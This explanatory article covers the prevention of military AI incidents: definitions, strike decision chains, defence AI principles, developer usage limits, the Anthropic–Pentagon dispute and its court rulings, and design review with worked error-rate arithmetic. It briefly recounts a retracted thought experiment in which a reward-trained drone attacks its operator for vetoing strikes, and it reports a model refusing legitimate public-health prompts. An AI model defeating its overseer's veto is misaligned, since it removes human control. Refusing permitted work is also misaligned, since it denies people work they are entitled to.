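# Preventing military AI incidents: ethical practice by developers and operators before harm occurs

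## What a military AI incident is, and what preventing one by ethical practice means

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that otherwise needs human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in satellite images, merging reports from many sensors, proposing targets, and steering drones and missiles. Some of it is decades old. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher who began her career in the US Navy, recalls in Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* that nobody on her ship called its Aegis weapon system AI, although it would meet various definitions today. The scale of investment is newer. For 2024, the US Department of Defense requested $1.8 billion for AI and machine learning, plus $1.4 billion for a project to link vehicles, sensors and people through AI.

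When a military AI system errs, or when people wrongly trust it, people whom nobody meant to attack can die, or states can enter a clash that neither side wanted. To prevent this, developers and armed forces can rule out some uses, review designs, train the people who rely on the system's output and decide in advance who may stop an operation. After an incident, they can investigate, correct what went wrong and compensate those harmed. Comparing prevention with response requires some agreement on which harms count, which is difficult for organisations whose work includes harming people on purpose.

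### Incident, near miss and hazard

A military AI incident is an event in which the behaviour of an AI system, or people's reliance on it, contributes to unintended harm in a defence setting. A near miss is a chain of events that would have ended in such harm if nothing had interrupted it. A hazard is a condition, such as a software flaw, an outdated database or an exhausted crew, that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet started one.

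The word "unintended" here excludes harm that the operators meant to cause. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, leaves the word out of its definition. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is anything that "could plausibly lead" to one of these. Under a literal reading, a guided missile that destroys an enemy tank just as its operators intended would be an AI incident, since it injures people and wrecks property.

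The OECD also runs a monitor that labels news events automatically, and it applies "incident" and "hazard" very broadly in some of its military entries. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* describes private companies that used AI to analyse satellite images and published what they found about American forces. The monitor classed this as an incident, although the software apparently worked as the companies intended. The OECD's *US and UAE Launch Joint Military AI Task Force* (2026) concerns a group of about 20 experts who had not yet built anything, and the monitor labelled the group's creation a hazard. It gave the same label to the Pentagon's new AI strategy of January 2026, covered in the OECD's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy for Military Dominance* (2026). The OECD does not present these entries as its official view. Still, if creating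 a task force counts as a hazard, then so does nearly all military AI, and the term is too broad for a safety officer to use.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD paper behind these definitions, classes near misses as hazards. This keeps the categories simple but loses information, because a near miss shows which barrier held and how late it held. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting schemes in safety-critical industries, lists the "level of risk materialization" among seven things that the designer of such a scheme has to decide.

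American legislators have proposed two further definitions. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a House draft under which a "covered AI incident" would include events where a system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, leaves its approved guardrails, or materially degrades in performance. The draft uses the word "unintended" but puts harm, near misses and hazards in one class. The House passed its defence bill, including the reporting programme, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) shows that the two chambers had still not agreed on a final text by 17 November.

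The other proposal is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June. Its "covered incidents" are mostly security events: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), foreign espionage, poisoned training data, and dangerous capabilities that a contractor failed to disclose. A strike that kills civilians because an analyst misread a screen is not on the list, although the Secretary of Defense could add it under a catch-all clause.

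A broad definition of "incident" makes sense in a reporting scheme, where missing a report probably does more harm than receiving an unnecessary one. But it makes the number of reported incidents a poor measure of whether prevention works, because that number would rise as people reported more diligently.

The same software flaw can be a hazard, a near miss or an incident, depending on whether and when someone catches it. Suppose the tracking software of an air-defence gun can mistake a returning friendly helicopter for a drone. If the gun fires and hits the helicopter, this is an incident on almost any definition. If a crew member notices the mistake and cuts the firing circuit, it is a near miss. If a technician finds the fault in the workshop, it is a hazard.

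An incident can occur even when the software makes no mistake. Suppose an image-recognition program correctly labels a pickup truck as a model that a militia favours. A targeting officer short of time takes the label as evidence that the people inside are fighters, and a family dies. This is an incident because reliance on the output contributed to harm that the officer did not intend. Perset and Aranda's definition also covers it, since they count misuse as "use", whether intentional or not. The House draft is less clear, because a contractor's lawyer could argue that the officer, not the AI system, caused the deaths. If the officer knew that the passengers were civilians and used the label as cover, the harm was intended. That is a crime rather than an incident, though Perset and Aranda's wording covers it as well. This distinction is awkward because the company that built the program could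 have foreseen both outcomes but intended neither.

The third case is the "rogue drone". In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's account, quoted with its later correction on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2023), described a simulated test in which a drone was meant to destroy missile sites and a human gave the final go or no-go. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked its operator for preventing it from doing so. Undark recounts that many people, including reporters, believed the story. Hamilton then explained that it was a thought experiment, though he maintained that the outcome was plausible. The correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, includes the statement "We've never run that experiment"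 and adds that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated.

Even the original version of the story described, at most, a hazard that testers found in time, since a simulated attack on a simulated operator injures nobody. After the correction, there was no test and no system, so there was no incident, near miss or hazard to record. The story is not evidence of how often drones turn on their operators, but it does give anyone reviewing a system that learns from rewards a useful question to ask, which is whether the system gains anything by defeating the person who can veto its actions.

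### From the laboratory to the strike

Developers build a model or system. Integrators connect it to data, other software and military procedure. Operators use it or act on its output, as analysts, weapon crews or targeting officers. A commander orders or approves the use of force and is responsible for what the unit does. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) similarly distinguishes developers, integrators and users in its discussion of AI in decisions to go to war. The groups overlap. For example, a lawyer may check a system during development and again when a ministry adopts it.

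Müller and colleagues think that research and public debate neglect the integrators. One of their examples, which involves no AI, is a group chat on the Signal app in which senior US officials planned an operation in Yemen. A journalist ended up in the chat because an automatic contact suggestion had stored a wrong number on an official's phone. The encryption worked, but the consumer phone was a poor fit for military procedure, and that fit is the integrator's responsibility. In the pickup truck case, an integrator might have chosen whether the officer's screen showed "vehicle type" or "possible hostile".

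In rough outline, a strike begins with analysts, who collect images, intercepted signals and reports, detect something of interest, identify it and track it. Staff officers nominate it as a target and rank it against others. Planners and legal advisers check that it is a lawful target and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander approves or refuses the strike, a crew or a weapon engages the target, and analysts assess the damage. AI can be used at any of these steps, and an early error affects the later ones until somebody catches it.

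A decision-support system provides information or recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. Müller and colleagues describe uses ranging from spotting vehicles in an image, through finding patterns in enemy movements, to presenting probable scenarios and recommending courses of action. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. What the U.S. Senate bill calls a semi-autonomous weapon falls between the two. Its software may identify targets, cue them to the operator, rank them and time the shot, but it engages only targets an operator has selected.

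Everything therefore depends on the word "selected", which can apply even when an operator exercises little judgment. An operator who confirms each line of a machine-ranked list in a few seconds has selected every target on it. This is one reason not to equate military AI with autonomous weapons. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) sets those weapons aside to study the risks of intelligence, command and mission-support software. US policy on weapons developed around autonomy, with Directive 3000.09 of 2012. A proposal in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would update that policy to also cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force.

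### What proactive ethics adds to law and engineering

Proactive ethics means identifying whom a system could wrong and changing its design, use or staffing before it causes harm. It draws on a distinction in moral philosophy between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility means answering for an outcome that has already happened, through blame, liability or repair. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or avoid an outcome, such as a lifeguard's responsibility for swimmers, which exists even when nobody drowns.

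David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy at the University of California, San Diego, helped develop an algorithm for studying the structure of the human brain. He came to believe that intelligence agencies were probably using it, because communication within a brain resembles communication within a terrorist cell. "I feel guilty that I wasn't awake to it prior to this," he told Undark, and then asked what his obligations as a researcher were. Although his guilt can't change the past, his question has practical answers, such as asking who else might want the algorithm and turning some of them down.

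Several people can hold forward-looking duties at once without any of them being at fault. This makes such duties suited to prevention, whereas after an incident there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. But shared duties can easily go unperformed, a familiar problem in large organisations.

Ethical practice can require more than obeying the law. Some of the US allies that Stanley-Lockman surveyed treat legal compliance as the minimum for responsible AI. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians, and lawyers review new weapons against it, but it places few limits on surveillance, for example. A force may stay within the law while its software maps the habits of every household in a district for months. Someone still has to ask whether people with no part in the war should live under such surveillance.

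Safety engineers ask whether a system does what its specification requires. Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, offers a hypothetical in Undark's article that shows what this can miss. A system trained on American data to recognise friendly forces learns that friendly soldiers tend to be tall, and tags short people as enemies. If the specification demands 95 per cent accuracy and the test data come from the same source, the system may well pass. The specification does not state which people must not bear the remaining five per cent of errors. Good safety engineers do raise such points, so the difference lies more in the question being asked than in the profession of the person asking it. Once somebody has asked for error rates by group, measuring them is ordinary engineering.

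Daniels and Williams (2020), in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, describe a design choice that involves law, engineering and ethics. They worked on a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, for a machine that moves ahead of a patrol and tries to distinguish threats from civilians. It is not a weapon. The law requires soldiers to treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A system that is uncertain about someone must therefore refer the case to a human operator before doing anything that could cause that person disproportionate harm. Engineers have to design the system so that the operator has enough time to review the case. If an operator needs ten seconds to judge an image and the machine proceeds after four, the legal presumption has no practical effect.

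The ethical question is which people the machine will tend to be uncertain about. They might include a deaf man who does not react to a spoken warning, or a child who runs. A team that considers them early can add a light signal, lengthen the wait or keep the machine out of certain streets. Daniels and Williams want this analysis to begin well before formal procurement and to include a plain-language record of legal and ethical risks. They accept that this will require staff and paperwork. They argue from experience on one project and offer no measurements of harm avoided.

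### Published principles, and the case of "governable"

Defence ministries have put much of this thinking into lists of principles. The US Department of Defense promised guiding principles in its 2018 AI strategy, and the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, drafted them. The board's *AI Principles* records two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI experts, two practical exercises and 13 meetings of a working group that included partner countries. The board says the process took 12 months, while Stanley-Lockman counts 15, starting in July 2018. The department adopted the principles in February 2020. Its AI was to be responsible (people exercise judgement and answer for outcomes), equitable (free of unintended bias that harms people), traceable (experts can understand and audit it), reliable (tested within a defined domain of use) and governable.

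In August 2021, the United States was still the only country to have adopted ethical principles for defence AI, according to Stanley-Lockman, with France and Australia closest behind. NATO followed that October with an AI strategy and its own principles, including governability. Müller and colleagues point out that the strategy's public summary refers throughout to developing and using AI, but mentions integration only in connection with interoperability. The summary barely mentions the people who would have to put the principles into practice inside a headquarters.

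The board defines "governable" to mean that a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and that people or automatic mechanisms can disengage or deactivate it when it shows "unintended escalatory or other behavior". This definition is hard to disagree with or violate because it does not specify who deactivates the system, on what sign, within how many seconds, or who has checked that the switch works. Daniels and Williams made this general complaint when the principles were new, arguing that "reliability" and "equitability" frame the problem well but are difficult to turn into engineering. The board also acknowledges that principles can conflict. For example, a ship's defensive gun that shuts down at every doubtful radar track is highly governable but may leave the ship undefended.

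The principle can prevent incidents only if it is turned into a requirement that a person can fail to meet. This could be a test in which engineers feed the gun false tracks and measure how long it takes to stop, a duty for a named crew member to deactivate the gun when two sensors disagree, or a control such as a circuit that keeps the gun from firing when the data link drops.

The U.S. Senate bill would write this conversion into law. Before a system is deployed for high-consequence uses such as support to lethal targeting, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it has been realistically tested, that trained operators have clear procedures for how to override or shut it down and when they must do so, and that logs exist for later investigators. The bill had only been introduced and sent to committee in June 2026, so it binds nobody. Even if enacted, it would guarantee that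 a shutdown procedure exists, but not that an operator under pressure would use it in time. That depends on training and on what happens to people who stop an operation and turn out to be wrong.

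## Limits that developers set on military use

A developer can act earlier than any operator, because it decides what to supply and on what terms. It can refuse a use, publish a usage policy, negotiate contract terms, build restrictions into the software, state where the system is unreliable, or send its own engineers to work alongside the customer. Several of these measures work only if somebody notices a violation, and the developer has little chance of noticing one on a classified network.

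### What each limit can prevent

Declining a use is the simplest limit because nobody then has to monitor anything. But refusal doesn't affect what the developer has already released. A researcher in David Danks's position who refuses to help an intelligence agency still can't recall an algorithm that the agency has read about in a journal. A developer also can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

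A usage policy lists the uses that a developer forbids to its customers in general, while a contract term binds one customer, who may have negotiated it. Both can prevent misuse by a customer who reads the terms and intends to follow them, and both give the developer grounds to stop supplying a customer who breaks them. But armed forces often get a model through an integrator, which agrees to the terms, and the analyst who types the prompts may never see them.

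A lawsuit provides the best public evidence of what a developer can see. In 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models made for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that records them cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot alter a model or shut it down once it is in place. Judge Rita Lin therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

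Anthropic would learn of a breach, if at all, through an integrator, a leak or the press. Even asking about one can make officials distrust the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a data-analysis firm and military integrator, about Claude's role in the operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic put these reports into the court record. It suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running.

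Technical restrictions do not depend on the customer's good faith. Developers can train a model to refuse certain tasks or add a filter that blocks requests for them. The commercial version of Claude has both. But a model cannot always tell from a request what the result will be used for. An instruction to list the trucks in a set of images could come from a flood-relief team or a targeting cell. Restrictions also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal in an air-defence centre could contribute to an incident.

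A developer can also state the limits of a system's reliability by reporting which tasks it has tested, under what conditions, and how often the system fails. This helps a buyer who would otherwise misuse the system out of ignorance. But the information is only advice, so a hurried buyer can ignore it, and the developer has no breach to detect.

Engineers on site see the most. An engineer with a security clearance who works beside the integrator can notice that a screen presents a guess as a fact and get it changed that afternoon. But the engineer may not be allowed to describe the problem to colleagues who lack a clearance, and can stay only as long as the customer agrees.

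### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find and label objects in drone video, so that analysts did not have to watch all of it. Google was an early contractor. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Within days it published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, though it said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

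Google's refusal kept its staff and software out of later work on Maven but did not stop the project. Other firms took over, and Palantir became the main integrator. In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. This broke no agreement because Google had made the promise to the public, not to a contractual partner. A year later Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had contracts with Google, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic, and that Anthropic was the last of the four not to supply a new internal military network.

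### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic had been a willing supplier. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described it as the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks. The company had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, its policy for defence users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

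The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 9 January 2026 the demand became general policy when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. He gave the order in the department's AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), one of three memoranda it issued that day (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). In the section heading, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

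The clause makes the law, as the government's own lawyers interpret it, the only limit on use. The law leaves much about autonomous weapons unrestricted, because the main American rules on human judgement are in Directive 3000.09, which is Defense Department policy. The department can rewrite it without asking Congress or a supplier.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. He offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

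Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats seem inconsistent, since the designation treats Claude as too dangerous to use, while the Act would force Anthropic to supply it because national security requires it.

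Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered Claude only where they used it as a direct part of contracts with the department.

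Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war, and that the company had sought a role in approving operations and had become hostile in the press.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case went on. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

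Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company should have had a hearing first. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252 of the military procurement code, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She noted that the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

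On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way by two to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the statute did not require a bad motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment. The majority relied instead on the company's control over training, because the department will need newer versions and Anthropic decides how each one behaves.

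ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's observation that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it does not want done. Training a model to refuse a task is the limit that depends least on the customer's honesty, but if it can count as manipulation, it is also the limit most likely to get any developer excluded. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the Act did not cover a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions.

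The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas pointed to the timing, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years without losing business, and the department acted only after the company refused the contract term. Lin pointed to Michael's complaint about the press and to a 4 March email in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". He sent it the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a danger. Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model.

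These findings are easier to reconcile than the judgments. The refusal probably triggered the designation, but Lin's evidence makes it hard to believe that officials seriously expected sabotage.

By late November 2026 the designation under the 2018 Act was still in force. The department could remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors have to act only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing. Lin's injunction still blocked the other designation, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

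Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

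### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the agreement allows all lawful purposes but rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said that the models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and that its engineers with security clearances would stay involved. Part of the wording it released bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so this limit changes if the policy does.

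Amodei told his staff in a memorandum, later obtained by the press, that the agreed "safety layer" was "safety theater". His opinion deserves somewhat less weight because he was a competitor who had just lost the customer. OpenAI's approach has one practical advantage over a usage policy alone, which is that a developer that runs the model itself and has people on site may see misuse that Anthropic, judging by the evidence in court, could not. It is harder to tell from outside whether that developer would be free to act on what it saw.

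Less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. The department had made the "all lawful uses" clause a condition for Anthropic's place on GenAI.mil, so the two companies presumably agreed to it or to something similar. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns supports this inference.

### What the two limits did not cover in Iran

The campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after the ban, and the phase-out period allowed the department to keep using Claude. According to press reports, Claude was used within Maven, by then a platform for intelligence and targeting. Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military confirmed it was using advanced AI tools and said that people made the final decisions.

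If both accounts are right, neither of Anthropic's limits applied. The ban on mass surveillance protected Americans, and the people under observation were in Iran. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare covered force used without human involvement, whereas in Maven, Claude would have been part of a decision-support system. Anthropic's policy expressly permitted foreign intelligence analysis, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Leaked findings attribute it to US forces. If a person approved the target, the strike would have fallen outside both limits, whatever part Maven played in it.

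Anthropic and the department could therefore both have kept to the disputed terms while an analyst relied on a wrong summary and civilians died. Amodei's argument about reliability applies here too, at least in part. If Claude makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone, its proposals need careful checking, but the two limits did not require anyone to check them. A term aimed at this risk, which was not the subject of the public dispute, might have required operators to see the source images, or ruled out target nomination until the department had measured error rates on that task.

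Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the limits on these two uses would have changed little in the short run. The two sides were mostly fighting over who would decide about such uses later.

### Should a supplier set limits at all?

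Anthropic bases its case on the premise that a developer knows how its models fail. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not an attempt to second-guess how it conducts operations. The company that trained a model has usually seen it fail in many tests that a customer never ran.

Critics reply that a vendor cannot judge operations because it doesn't know what the alternative is, and sometimes the alternative to an unreliable machine is an exhausted crew with no machine. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. No commander would want to make that call with a missile on the way. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational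 decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is accurate, requiring such a call was a poor way to handle exceptions.

Setting a limit on a whole category of use in advance avoids most of this difficulty, because nobody at the company has to assess a particular operation. Another weakness of the premise is that Anthropic cannot see the prompts and so learns little about how Claude fails in the field, while the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Each side knows things the other doesn't, which supports a duty to exchange test results more clearly than it supports a veto for either side.

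The next premise is that nobody has shown the system to be reliable enough for the use in question. Anthropic had treated the model's unpredictability as a reason not to let it choose whom to kill. At the hearing in May, Katsas took it as a reason for the government to distrust the supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes him as saying that "the model is still unpredictable".

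People who agree that a system is unproven may still think that an elected government should decide how much risk to take. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post reproduced by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a mission-critical vendor keeping control over lawful uses. That worry is reasonable, because a military that plans around a tool needs to know that the tool will work.

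A government's right to decide how it fights does not by itself oblige a particular company to supply the means. Amodei conceded that the department could choose contractors "most aligned with their vision", and Anthropic offered to help with the handover. Elected legislators could also settle the matter. Anthropic complained that the law on surveillance had not caught up, and a statute on AI surveillance would give the company much less reason for its own rule.

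The argument from reliability also supports a ban only until tests show good performance. This reasoning suits autonomous weapons better than mass surveillance, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective without removing the concern about it.

The surveillance limit therefore also depends on the premise that whoever foresees a misuse shares responsibility for it. Danks felt he had missed this kind of forward-looking responsibility. A developer that supplies its system to a customer despite expecting the customer to misuse it has helped cause the harm.

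The usual objection is that refusal achieves nothing, because a less careful supplier will replace the developer that refuses. There is some historical support for this, since Maven continued without Google and OpenAI had an agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. A developer that leaves also loses its chance to correct mistakes from inside.

One reply is that a company is still responsible for its own actions, even if a rival would have done the same. That may ease consciences at the company, but it doesn't protect anyone in the path of a strike. A more practical reply is that replacing a company takes time and can change the terms. The department allowed six months to remove Claude, and OpenAI presented limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as part of its own deal. Anthropic's public refusal may have made those limits easier to obtain, though OpenAI might have asked for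 them anyway. The two cases also don't show that the replacements were less careful. It is hard to identify an incident that any of these limits prevented, and a limit that worked would leave little evidence.

Refusal would be more effective if several leading developers held to the same limits, because the department could not then simply switch suppliers. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it less likely that they will. Henderson warned in her dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

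## Reviewing a design before a system is fielded

Armed forces can set their own limits on a system when they review its design, instead of leaving this to the supplier. They usually know better than the supplier where and against whom they will use it. In a design review, people with the power to change or refuse a system examine its purpose, hazards, legality and test results. For example, an army might review software that searches drone images for military vehicles and flags them for an analyst.

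### From intended use to monitoring

The reviewers first agree on what the software is for, in terms specific enough to test. "Flags possible military vehicles in daylight images of open country, for an analyst to check" is specific enough for a tester to measure performance and for a commander to tell when a mission falls outside it. "Support to intelligence analysis" is too vague. The reviewers also write down excluded uses, such as searching towns, identifying individuals, or sending flags straight to a list of targets, because uses tend to spread once a system is in service. Project Maven, for example, began as a way to label drone video and grew into a platform for targeting.

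They then ask whom the software could harm. In this case, that includes drivers of buses, water tankers and farm lorries, aid workers in convoys, and friendly troops in captured vehicles. Someone who knows the district may add people the engineers would miss, such as families moving house on flatbed trucks covered with tarpaulin.

Reviewers can find hazards by starting from a harm and working backwards. For example, a family in a bus might die because a commander approved a strike. The commander relied on an analyst, who had passed on a flag that the software raised because its training images contained few buses with luggage on the roof. Other chains start with a delayed image, a decoy, or, as press reports describe in the Minab case, an old record that still lists a school as a military building.

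Military Standard 882E, the US standard for system safety, ranks the controls that can break these chains. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by reducing it through the design, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and finally using procedures and training. An army that follows this order would stop the software from searching towns before considering an on-screen warning, because a tired analyst can ignore a warning.

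Testers then measure how often the software fails under the conditions in the statement of use. They should break the errors down by the groups of people at risk, and test the analyst and the software together, because the army will use them together. Rare failures are hard to rule out, because a system that makes no serious mistake in *n* independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 trials without a serious mistake, the rate could still be about one per cent, or 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 uses.

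A named official then approves the system, approves it with conditions, sends it back or rejects it, and explains the decision in writing. An approval should have an expiry date, because the software, the enemy and the place of use will all change.

After fielding, the unit monitors whether the system still performs as it did in the tests. For the detector, the unit could log the share of flags that analysts confirm each week and suspend use if it drops sharply. Missed vehicles are much harder to monitor, because nobody looks at images the software did not flag unless the unit sets aside time to sample them.

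### Why two flags in three can be wrong

Suppose the images contain 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. The detector finds 95 per cent of the military objects and wrongly flags two per cent of the other 9,900. It raises 95 correct flags and 198 false ones, so only 32 per cent of its flags are correct.

The detector classifies 98 per cent of all objects correctly, mostly because it leaves 9,702 civilian objects alone, and would pass a specification that demanded 95 per cent accuracy. But civilian objects outnumber military ones by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the military objects do. If *p* is the share of objects that are military, *s* the share of these that the detector finds, and *f* the share of civilian objects that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

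Each term in the formula suggests a design change. Engineers can raise the threshold at which the software flags an object, which lowers *f* but also *s*. They can also require a second sensor to confirm each flag, or the army can restrict the search to areas where other intelligence already places a military unit, which raises *p*. The table gives plausible effects, again with invented numbers.

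| Version | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Military objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 95 | 198 | 32% | 5 |
| Stricter threshold (finds 80%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| Second sensor (confirms 90% of correct flags and 10% of false ones) | 86 | 20 | 81% | 14 |
| Original detector, in an area with 1,000 objects, 100 of them military | 95 | 18 | 84% | 5 |
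| Original detector, in an area with 10,000 objects, 20 of them military | 19 | 200 | 9% | 1 |

The stricter threshold misses four times as many military objects. That could be acceptable when the army is choosing targets but dangerous when it is looking for an ambush. The second sensor helps this much only if its errors are independent of the detector's. A thermal camera may reveal a wooden decoy that looks real on an ordinary camera, but a second program trained on the same photographs as the detector will probably make the same mistakes. Restricting the area is easy and doesn't cause the software to miss any more objects inside it, but the software then can't find vehicles where nobody expected them.

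Even at 80 per cent, one flag in five is wrong, so no version in the table should feed a target list directly. The screen should show "possible vehicle, check image" and the share of similar flags that turned out to be right, rather than "military vehicle, 95%". The reviewers also have to ask who will check the flags. At two minutes a flag, 293 flags take almost ten hours. If the unit has one analyst and one hour, it cannot rely on human review of every flag, and the army has to reduce the flags or find more analysts.

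### New terrain, weather and deception

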